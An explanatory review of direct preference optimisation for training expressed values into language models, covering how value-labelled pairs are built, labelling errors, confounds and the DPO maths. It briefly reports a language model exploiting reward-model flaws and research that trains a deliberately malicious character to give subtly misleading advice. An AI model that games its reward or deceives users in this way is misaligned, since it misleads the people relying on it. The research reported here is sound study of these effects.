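# Direct preference optimisation on value-labelled data, and whether its results hold in larger models

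## What is trained, and what it means for a result to scale

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair labelled as better. Rafailov and colleagues published it in 2023 as a simpler way to train on human preferences. The method does not define "better". If the better response in every pair is the more honest one, or the one that puts other people's welfare first, training pushes the model towards responses of that kind. Researchers have used DPO this way to change the values expressed in a model's responses.

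Most of these experiments used models of roughly 3 to 13 billion parameters, and a few went up to about 30 billion. The largest models in use are far bigger, so anyone who wants to apply the results to them has to know which results still hold at that size.

### From raw text to assistant

A typical chatbot is trained in three stages, which *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes for readers without a technical background. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model writes fluently and has absorbed a great deal of information, but it continues text rather than answering questions, so it may well respond to a question with more questions.

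Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. The model then follows instructions, but according to Chalkidis, it still falls short in capturing what users intend.

SFT gives the model only responses to imitate, while preference training, the last stage, also gives it responses to move away from. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. A paid annotator or another language model may assign the labels. They may also be set when the pair is written, as when someone deliberately writes one honest response and one evasive one.

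When DPO appeared, the standard way to use such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They train it until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. This training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started.

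RLHF works but is awkward to run, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) list the main reasons in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model takes a lot of computation and good preference data, and PPO needs another network, a critic, to estimate how well the language model is doing. The reinforcement learning stage can also go wrong, for instance when the language model finds responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. A plain PPO set-up uses four networks, counting the frozen copy of the starting model that the penalty requires, while DPO uses two.

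Algebra made the saving possible. For any reward model and strength of penalty, there is exactly one best language model, and a formula for it. The formula can be inverted to recover the reward from the language model and the frozen copy, called the reference model, up to a constant that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The change in a response's log-probability from the reference model can therefore stand in for its score. DPO training widens the gap between the chosen response's change and the rejected response's, using ordinary gradient descent on a fixed file of pairs. It needs no separate reward model or fresh responses.

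DPO's timing also helped. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most open "aligned" models had been trained only with SFT. DPO took some months to get right, partly because it needed surprisingly low learning rates. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the accompanying textbook, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models later trained with DPO or a variant of it. The chapter also reports that reinforcement learning does slightly better in several comparisons, but that the data usually matters far more than the algorithm. DPO's slight disadvantage is therefore fairly acceptable for experiments on values, which mostly vary the data.

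### Model size and LoRA

A model's size is its number of parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. An 8B model has eight billion of them. Size is only one factor in what a model can do, but it is convenient to study because developers often release the same design in several sizes.

Training every weight of even a small model takes a lot of hardware. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) did so for models of 3B to 8B parameters, using eight Nvidia H100 processors for each 8B run. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the common way to avoid this. It freezes the original weights and trains two much smaller matrices for each selected weight matrix. The product of the two has the same shape as the frozen matrix, and the model adds it to that matrix.

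The rank is the inner dimension of that product, and it sets how many numbers are trained. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the two added matrices hold 4,096 × 16 numbers each, or 131,072 together, less than 1% of the original.

The trained matrices form an adapter that can be stored and swapped separately from the model. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) relies on this to train one adapter per value on a single frozen 8B model, then combine the adapters for the two values that matter most to a given user and question.

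LoRA makes comparisons across model sizes a little harder to interpret, because keeping the adapter's rank fixed does not quite keep the intervention fixed. A rank-16 adapter trains more parameters on a 70B model than on an 8B model of similar design, but those parameters are a smaller share of the model's weights.

### Four meanings of "value"

Researchers who report training a value into a model may mean different things by "value". Chalkidis complains that researchers often use the word to pass off narrow service objectives as universal human values. "Expressed value" is a safer term because it refers to something a reader can identify in a model's responses, with no claim about inner beliefs. It covers all four uses of "value" in the DPO experiments.

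**Traits visible in text.** *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) covers fifteen traits, including honesty, curiosity, humour and privacy. Its guide for annotators treats mentions of the assistant's limitations or capabilities as the mark of honesty, and jokes or playful language as the mark of humour. In an invented example of a preference pair for honesty, a user describes a mole and asks whether it is dangerous. In the chosen response, the assistant admits that it cannot examine skin and recommends a doctor. In the rejected one, it declares the mole harmless. This notion of honesty is rather thin, because a response could mention the assistant's limits, get the facts wrong and still be labelled honest.

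**Psychological values.** Poole and Jahanbakhsh start from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's refined theory of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and self-directed action. No value is good or bad in itself, and people rank them differently. The theory arranges them in a circle, with values that share a motivation next to each other and conflicting values far apart. In one of the scenarios, somebody is offered a six-month funded residency, but their elderly neighbours and their sister, who has newborn twins, depend on their regular help. In a pair that trains achievement, the chosen response would recommend taking the residency and the rejected one would recommend staying. To train caring, the labels would be swapped.

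Arora and colleagues doubt that Schwartz's scheme suits chatbots. Its survey items presuppose an agent with coherent preferences about the world, and in their view its values are hard to interpret and hard to convey in conversation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh like the scheme for its precise definitions, its validated questionnaire, and the way its circle of values captures trade-offs. The objection seems strongest against giving the questionnaire to a model, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh give it to people and score the model on the advice it gives.

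**Stances on disputed topics.** Bhatia and colleagues treat a value as a position on a topic such as immigration, abortion or the death penalty. They ask the model many questions about a topic, sample several responses to each, and estimate the probability that each response supports, opposes or stays neutral. The average probabilities are the model's value on that topic, so a model at 0.6 support, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 oppose leans clearly in favour. In one pair printed in the paper, the question is how to handle violent criminals. One response calls the death penalty just and necessary for the worst crimes, while the other argues for rehabilitation because execution is irreversible and risks killing someone wrongly convicted. Either response can be labelled as chosen, and the experiments include both labellings.

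**Traits in a constitution.** A constitution is a written list of the traits or principles a model is meant to acquire. In *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), each of eleven characters, from sarcastic to loving to deliberately malicious, has a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The chosen response comes from a teacher model instructed to play the character, and the rejected one comes from the model being trained, without those instructions. The paper's example replies to a question about where to buy steroids illustrate the contrast, although they were generated before and after training and are not a training pair. The original Llama 3.1 8B refuses flatly in one sentence, while the caring version gently steers the user towards healthier approaches.

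*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) splits a constitution into separate values. For each of 49 of these values, it trains a separate copy of each model on 4,000 preference pairs.

These meanings require different changes in a model. The two death-penalty responses reach opposite conclusions, while the two steroid responses both decline to help and differ only in manner. A larger model might learn one kind of contrast more easily than the other, so a result about a caring tone would be weak evidence about training a stance on immigration.

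### Three questions about scale

Whether value training "scales" is really three questions, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether the same recipe still moves the intended value in a larger model. To carry over, a result should keep its direction and roughly its strength. Suppose training raises the share of responses that express honesty from 20% to 60% in an 8B model, but only from 20% to 25% in a 70B model. The direction is the same, but the effect is so much weaker that the result has not carried over in any useful sense.

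Another question is whether the recipe or dataset that works best in a small model also works best in a large one. This is what matters to a team that can do many small runs but only one large one, and it requires only that the ranking stay the same. Say dataset A adds 30 percentage points and dataset B adds 20 in the small model. If they add 12 and 8 in the large model, the effects have shrunk a lot, but a team relying on the small trial would still have chosen the right dataset. If they add 12 and 15, the team would have chosen the wrong one.

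Training for one value can also change how the assistant expresses other values, how readily it refuses dangerous requests, or how much it talks as if it were a person. A larger model could show the intended shift at full strength while these side effects grow, shrink or change in kind. Researchers who measured only the target value would miss these changes.

Each also needs different evidence. A clean test of the effect needs two or more sizes from one model family. Comparing an 8B Llama model with a 13B OLMo model gives weaker evidence, because the two also differ in their pretraining text and much else. A test of the ranking needs at least two recipes at each size, and a test of side effects needs measurements well beyond the target value.

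"The same recipe" is also ambiguous, since it can mean copying every setting or retuning them for the larger model. DPO has a setting called beta, which controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference model, and Lambert notes that its best value depends on both the model and the data. An experimenter who copies every setting from a small run might see a weak effect that retuning would restore. Copying tests whether the exact recipe transfers, while retuning tests the method and the dataset and is probably closer to what a developer would do in practice.

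### The sizes in the experiments

Four of the studies cover the following range.

| Study | Meaning of "value" | Models trained | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Stances | Llama 3 at 3B and 8B, Qwen3 at 4B and 8B | All |
| Maiya and colleagues | Constitution traits | Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA, rank 64 |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Schwartz values | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | LoRA, rank 16 |
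| Arora and colleagues | Traits in text | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-Nemo 12B, OLMo 2 13B | LoRA, rank 4 |

Only Bhatia and colleagues trained models of two sizes from the same family, and the larger is less than three times the size of the smaller. The studies used larger models mostly as tools. Bhatia and colleagues used a 72B model to write responses, Maiya and colleagues used a 70B model to write prompts, and Arora and colleagues used a 70B model to check labels. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also ran part of their evaluation on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model that they describe as larger than their 8B models. They could only prompt it, because DPO needs access to the weights.

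Nemotron 4 340B, a 2024 model on Lambert's list, is about 26 times the size of the largest model in the table and more than 40 times the size of the 8B models that appear in every row. The developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish parameter counts, so how those models compare in size is unknown. Nemotron shows that DPO can run at 340 billion parameters, but its developers were training a general assistant, not trying to shift one chosen value and measure the change.

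## How value-labelled preference pairs are made

A model trained with DPO learns about a value mainly from the difference between the two responses in each pair. The value gap is how much the responses differ in the values they express. Ideally the gap is wide and the responses are otherwise alike, because the model can also learn any other consistent difference, such as length. Researchers have tried to get such pairs by relabelling existing ones, by having a model write both sides of a conflict, by pairing responses from a coached model with responses from an uncoached one, and by asking people.

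### Relabelling existing pairs

Large preference datasets are free to download, but their labels mostly record which response was judged better or safer, not which showed more curiosity or respect for privacy. Arora and colleagues merged four of these datasets. People chose between responses in HH-RLHF, which centres on helpfulness and harmlessness, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, which centres on safety. HelpSteer2 has human ratings of several qualities, and UltraFeedback has labels from GPT-4.

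A language model, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, listed the values each response expressed, in a few words of its own choosing. For a target value such as honesty, the researchers then kept each pair in which honesty was on exactly one of the two lists. If it was on the rejected response's list, they swapped the labels so that the response expressing honesty always counted as chosen.

Suppose a user complains that a flatmate reads their messages whenever they leave their phone on the table. Response A recommends a passcode and hidden notifications. Response B sympathises and suggests a calm talk with the flatmate. The original annotator preferred A. The labelling model lists privacy and practicality for A, and empathy and practicality for B. The pair goes into the privacy set with A still preferred, and into the empathy set with B preferred instead. It cannot go into a practicality set, because both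 responses express that value. The annotator's original preference doesn't affect the finished pairs, so the four datasets serve only as a source of paired responses.

The researchers picked 15 values that each had at least 500 usable examples. Most of the values are desirable or neutral, but the researchers included deception and violence to study the effects on safety. To check the labels, they had three people annotate each of 100 examples per set. Each annotator saw the chosen response and four values, including the target, and could tick any number of them or none. In the last column below, the target counts as present if at least one of the three annotators ticked it.

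| Target value | Pairs | Share with swapped labels | Target confirmed by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 53% | 38% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 55% | 84% |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 54% | 54% |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 49% | 69% |
| Legality | 8,543 | 48% | 94% |
| Humour | 5,211 | 54% | 80% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 62% | 97% |
| Violence | 637 | 64% | 99% |

Across all 15 sets, 52% of pairs are swapped. The original annotators therefore preferred the response with the target value about half the time, so the value is not just a stand-in for general quality. The balance is worse for deception and violence, so a model trained on those two sets also learns, to some extent, to write responses that the original annotators liked less.

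The average confirmation rate is 77%. Arora and colleagues attribute the low rate for empathy to its being a "default" value. People expect every assistant to sound sympathetic, so they tick empathy only when a response goes well beyond the usual. Violence is easy to label, probably because a violent response from an assistant stands out. Curiosity often shows up as a follow-up question, which annotators tended to read as engagement instead.

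The other 62% of the chosen responses may well contain an ordinary amount of sympathy. But the rejected response may contain an ordinary amount too, and then the pair has hardly any value gap for DPO to learn from.

The checks covered only the chosen responses, so they cannot show whether the value is absent from the rejected ones, as the exactly-one rule also requires. A labelling model that uses its own words can easily get this wrong. If it writes "empathy" for one response and "compassion" for the other, the pair could enter the empathy set even though both responses are equally kind. Arora and colleagues also ran two larger models over the chosen responses in all the sets. Llama 3.3 70B confirmed the target value in 81% of them and Mistral Small 24B in 72%. Both models assigned about five of 16 possible labels to each response, which made a match more likely, but random guessing at that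 rate would have confirmed only 29%.

### Writing both sides of a conflict

Poole and Jahanbakhsh had models write pairs with a value gap instead of searching for them. Schwartz's theory sorts its 19 values into four broad groups. Achievement and power, for instance, belong to self-enhancement, while caring belongs to self-transcendence. The researchers paired values from different groups, which gave 132 combinations, and had GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini write roughly a dozen first-person scenarios for each combination. Every scenario ends with an open request for advice. The model that wrote it also wrote two short answers, one for each value, and was told to make both defensible to people with different priorities.

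Three models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini) then checked whether the two answers in each scenario really conflicted and whether the wording favoured one side. They also named one primary value and up to four secondary values for each answer, and scored each value 0, 0.5 or 1. A majority vote decided the final scores. The researchers discarded a scenario if either answer failed to express its intended value clearly, which left 1,501 scenarios.

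To train a model on a value such as achievement, the researchers took scenarios in which one answer scored 1 for achievement and the other scored less, and used the first as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one. An answer can express values besides the one it was written for, so one scenario could supply pairs for several values. They set aside about a sixth of the scenarios for testing and got around 137 pairs per value from the rest. Arora and colleagues' empathy set is nearly 500 times as large, and even their violence set has more than four times as many pairs.

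Adapters trained on the short answers wrote very brief advice that hardly engaged with the dilemma, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand both answers in each pair into fuller advice.

A pair that teaches one value always trains the model against another. In the residency dilemma, a pair that teaches achievement also teaches the model to disfavour caring. Each value is set against about fourteen others across the scenarios, so no single contrast should dominate. But those others all come from outside the value's own group. Achievement and power are in the same group, so they are never deliberately set against each other, and the pairs contain little that would teach a model to tell them apart.

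The scenarios also cover only a small share of what people ask chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages from real users, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's classifier found 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which involved a conflict between values. They counted only conflicts visible in the first message, so the true number is higher. Still, training on dilemmas gives a model no examples of how values such as achievement or caring should affect an email or a travel plan.

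### Pairing a teacher with its student

Maiya and colleagues' method always treats the teacher's response as chosen and the response of the student, the model being trained, as rejected, so nobody has to label values. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, is given a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that contains the whole constitution and describes the assistant as a new AI system that wants to express the traits it sets out. The prompt also forbids the teacher to mention those traits. GLM reasons in writing before it responds, so the researchers also wrote the first words of its reasoning, which commit it to a response that fits the character.

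Before training, the researchers remove the system prompt and the teacher's reasoning, so the student has to learn to show the character without being instructed to.

Some of the prompts come from LIMA, an existing set of general prompts. For the rest, the researchers wrote several prompts by hand for each statement in a constitution, and Llama 3.3 70B used these as examples to write many more. The targeted prompts made training much more efficient, presumably because they bring out traits that general prompts rarely would. The finished sets average about six million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each combination of model and character.

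For quality control, Maiya and colleagues tested early models and reworded the constitutions in light of the results, rather than having annotators check each pair for the trait. This catches badly phrased traits, but it is less good at catching individual prompts where the teacher ignored the constitution or the student happened to show the trait anyway.

The rejected responses are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained wrote them, but the chosen responses are not. Each new model, including a larger one, has to generate its own rejected responses, so the dataset changes with the model.

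### Asking people

People can also decide which response is better. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. They asked each person to have six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models responded to the opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which it did not show to the participant. PRISM has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

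Any two responses to the same message with different scores can become a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen response. The scores also record how strongly the person preferred it, which is missing from an ordinary pair. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted their own judgements. They linked every rating to a profile with survey answers and a self-description, so a researcher could build a set from religious participants only, for example. The sample is limited, though, because everyone wrote in English and the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

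However, a rating can't be treated as a value label, because someone may prefer a response about abortion for its clarity rather than its outlook. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, while alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with wide disagreement. Many of the preferences in PRISM are therefore probably based on something other than values.

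Meaning Alignment's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* describes a way to separate choosing values from judging how well outputs follow them. People would first decide which considerations should guide the response to a contentious prompt, then rank several outputs by how well each one carries out a given consideration, whether or not they like the result. The rankings could in principle become value-labelled pairs, although the proposal is to train a reward model on them.

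Even a perfect rater can only choose between the responses shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed how serious this limitation is. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected most of the responses to span two dimensions of values, one from traditional to secular-rational and the other from survival, which stresses economic and physical security, to self-expression. For a question about redecorating a living room, the self-expression response emphasises personal style and the survival response emphasises practical, durable furniture.

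People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models responded to the same prompts, their English responses clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, and their range covered only 41% of the participants' scores. When the researchers sampled four responses to a prompt, 60–80% of the sets contained no traditional response, and 60–80% contained no survival response. A bereaved user who wants religious consolation cannot show that preference if all four responses are secular. Adding models does not solve this, because they lean the same way.

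To get more varied responses, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, since each response is likely to differ from those already written. The sets covered both ends of both dimensions more often, although the instruction named neither dimension, and DPO on pairs from these sets shifted models much further. The model could evidently express values that it rarely expressed by default.

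The Community Alignment dataset, collected with this method, has 192,137 comparisons from 3,196 annotators in the same five countries. About 63% are in languages other than English. Annotators went through a training phase and attention tests. Some also gave written reasons for their choices, which people audited. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,559 comparisons. This overlap, which PRISM lacks, helps distinguish real disagreement about values from one annotator's careless choice.

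*PLURAL* (2026) uses a model to convert people's answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, into about 500,000 synthetic examples for 20 of those countries. Each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Checks on the dataset found that it preserved both the differences between countries and the diversity within them. The people surveyed never saw the responses, so how well the examples reflect their values depends heavily on how faithfully the model turned survey answers into realistic scenarios.

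### What the pairs cost

Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. For 1,500 people, that is about £15,750, or 58p for each set of responses a participant rated, excluding the costs of recruitment and running the models. Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say their experiments took about $900 and 24 hours of GPU time, which appears to include the evaluation as well as the data.

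The work needed to add another value varies even more. With a labelled collection of old pairs, making a new set takes almost no work if the value is common, but relabelling won't help if the value hardly occurs in the collection. Giving a teacher model a new character takes about ten sentences, some prompts and another batch of generated text. Human comparisons are expensive to collect, but others can reuse them for values the collectors never considered, provided the candidate responses differ in those values.

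### Errors in the labels

Relabelling and the checks on model-written scenarios both depend on a model's ability to recognise values in text. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this ability on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of ten values in a shorter version of Schwartz's scheme. They ran 21 models and analysed the 20 that reliably gave usable output. Their first answer was right 68% of the time, and the right value was among their top three answers 89% of the time.

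Those figures could overstate how well the models did, because the researchers kept only texts on which two other models agreed. On the other hand, the models received the names of the values without definitions, which may have made the task harder. Two human annotators, who did have definitions and examples, chose the same value for only 62% of the texts, so some of the apparent errors are surely reasonable alternative readings.

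About half of the models' errors fell on a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle, roughly twice the share expected by chance. Several of these confusions ran mostly in one direction. Models labelled 30% of universalism texts (concern for all people and nature) as benevolence (concern for those close to you), but only 3% of benevolence texts as universalism. If a collection held equal numbers of both, the set labelled "benevolence" would contain about 30 universalism texts for every 82 genuine benevolence texts. Adding more data would not help, because the same error would recur in the new pairs.

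The choice of labelling model therefore matters a lot. The best one in the test, Gemma 4 26B, was right 86% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Coder 14B labelled universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the error patterns of models from the same family were hardly more alike than those of unrelated models. This somewhat eases the concern that Poole and Jahanbakhsh's scenario writers and judges might share blind spots because they all came from OpenAI. Judging how strongly a value comes across is also difficult. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave GPT-4o-mini definitions of all 19 values, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with those of 51 people.

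If Mistral wrongly lists empathy for one of two equally neutral responses, the resulting pair has no real difference in empathy and mostly adds noise. When a judge has to pick the more traditional of two responses, an error can do more damage because it reverses the pair. Zhang and colleagues used such a judge, based on GPT-4o, in their training experiments. On 120 comparisons they had labelled by hand, it was right 86% of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. At 78% accuracy, 22 of every 100 pairs are reversed and offset 22 correct ones, leaving roughly the training effect of 56 correct pairs.

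### Differences other than the value

Text from another model can carry values that nobody meant to train. Arora and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study that used GPT-4 to rewrite responses to sound warmer, and it is one reason they prefer existing datasets. Existing preference datasets can have the same problem, since language models usually write their candidate responses.

The risk of teaching a model an unwanted trait is greatest when that trait appears on only one side of the pairs. GPT-4o expanded both responses in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's pairs, so any traits it added should largely cancel out. They may not cancel completely, since the earlier adapters learned to be brief even though both answers in each pair were short. In Maiya and colleagues' pairs, GLM wrote every chosen response and no rejected one. Training therefore reinforces GLM's common phrases, formatting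 and any political leanings along with the intended character, whether loving or sarcastic.

One control for this would be to train a student towards GLM's responses to the same prompts without the constitution, which would show how far GLM's ordinary style shifts the student. Using those responses as the rejected ones would remove much of the difference in style, but the rejected responses would no longer be on-policy.

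Accuracy can also get mixed up with the value. The malicious character's constitution calls for advice that sounds helpful but misleads, so many of the chosen responses to LIMA's general questions contain subtle mistakes. A student trained on them learns malice and factual error together. The two are hard to separate for this character, but this problem would be more troubling if a humorous teacher were careless with facts.

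Length is easier to control. Kirk and colleagues instructed all their models to stay within 50 words, partly so that participants would not favour a response for its length. Arora and colleagues' rule does not match lengths, and it may favour longer responses, because a longer response has room to express more values and a labelling model will probably list more for it. Whichever value is the target, the response labelled with it would then tend to be the longer one, and all 15 sets would also train the model to write longer responses. Comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses would be a quick check.

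*VISPA* (2026) takes a stricter approach, using pairs that keep the details of a scenario and reverse only the stance on the value. It uses them for activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations while it writes instead of retraining it, but such pairs would suit DPO as well. They work best for values that show in a judgement or a recommendation. Humour and warmth are expressed largely through style, so holding style fixed would remove most of the value gap.

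## How the DPO objective acts on value pairs

A finished file of preference pairs does not record which value its makers had in mind. The formula that turns the pairs into weight changes explains some failures that careful labelling cannot prevent. It also explains why a setting such as beta may have a different effect when it is copied from one run to another.

### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

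Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a response. The model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives that response the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The reference model, usually the model after SFT, gives it the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. A reward function $r(x,y)$ scores the response. If the target value is honesty, honest responses score higher.

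Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that RLHF already used:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses that the trained model writes. The second is the penalty for diverging from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to responses that are rare under the reference model. Beta ($\beta$) sets how much each unit of divergence subtracts from the objective.

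The best possible model under this objective has a formula:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy $\pi^*$ is optimal because the objective for a single prompt can be written as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\|\pi^*]$. The first term does not depend on $\pi_\theta$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$, so the objective is highest there.

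The optimum therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose an honest response earns 0.3 more reward than an evasive one. At a beta of 0.1, the odds of the honest response over the evasive one rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. At a beta of 1, they rise by a factor of about 1.35.

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so it is very expensive even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by solving the formula for the reward:

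$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chosen response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. What remains is to put the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and look for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. That gives the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

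$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log(1+e^{-m})\big],\qquad m=\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)$$

Here $m$ is the reward margin, the difference between the two responses' rewards, and $\log(1+e^{-m})$ equals $-\log\sigma(m)$. $\Delta_w$ is the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of training, $\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)$, and $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the rejected response.

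DPO uses only the differences between responses to the same prompt. It can teach a model that one response is more honest than another, but the pairs contain no information on whether either is honest enough.

### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

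Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. Beta scales the whole step. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ depends on how far the model has already moved on this pair.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected one's by 1. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.3})$, or about 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start, and the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.43.

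At a margin of 3 the weight would be under 0.05, so pairs that DPO has already separated have little further effect on training. At a margin of −3 it would be about 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate. However, the weight can give mislabelled pairs more influence than correct ones. If most pairs label the honest response as preferred and a few have their labels reversed, training on the correct majority pushes the reversed pairs towards negative margins, which increases their weights.

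The bracketed term covers every token in both responses. If the two responses open with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel exactly. From the first difference onwards, the objective does not distinguish the value from the rest of the text, so the model also learns consistent differences in length or tone.

The weight also doesn't depend on how likely the chosen response was initially. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO did more to strengthen stances the SFT model already favoured than those it rarely took. They attribute this to a stronger gradient when the preferred response starts out probable, but the starting weight is one half for every pair. A simpler explanation is that equal changes in log-odds produce unequal changes in percentages. Raising the log-odds by 2 takes a stance from 50% of responses to 88%, but from 2% to only 13%.

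### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The loss depends on the difference between the two changes, so many combinations give the same loss. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 4. The margin is again 0.1 × (−1 + 4) = 0.3, so the loss and gradient weight are the same as before. But the chosen response is now only 0.37 times as likely as it was, and the rejected one 0.018 times as likely. The probability they lost must have gone to responses outside the pair.

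Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse responses. It is harmless if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing.

To study it in the simplest setting, they used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees. The response is a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows some of their results, averaged over ten prompts and measured at the point where the chosen token's probability had fallen furthest.

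| Model | Preference trained | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No with a leading space; several forms of Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of No; yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

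The largest fall in log-probability in the table did no harm, because the probability moved to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. A fall for the chosen response is therefore a reason to read what the model now writes, but a poor guide to how much damage was done.

The effect appeared even when the models had to fit only one prompt and one token, and it also appeared without SFT. This counts against earlier researchers' explanations, which were limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, and the SFT stage. If capacity were the cause, larger models should show the effect less. It occurred at 1B, 2B and 8B, but these models come from three different families, so the comparison cannot be used to tell whether the effect gets better or worse with size.

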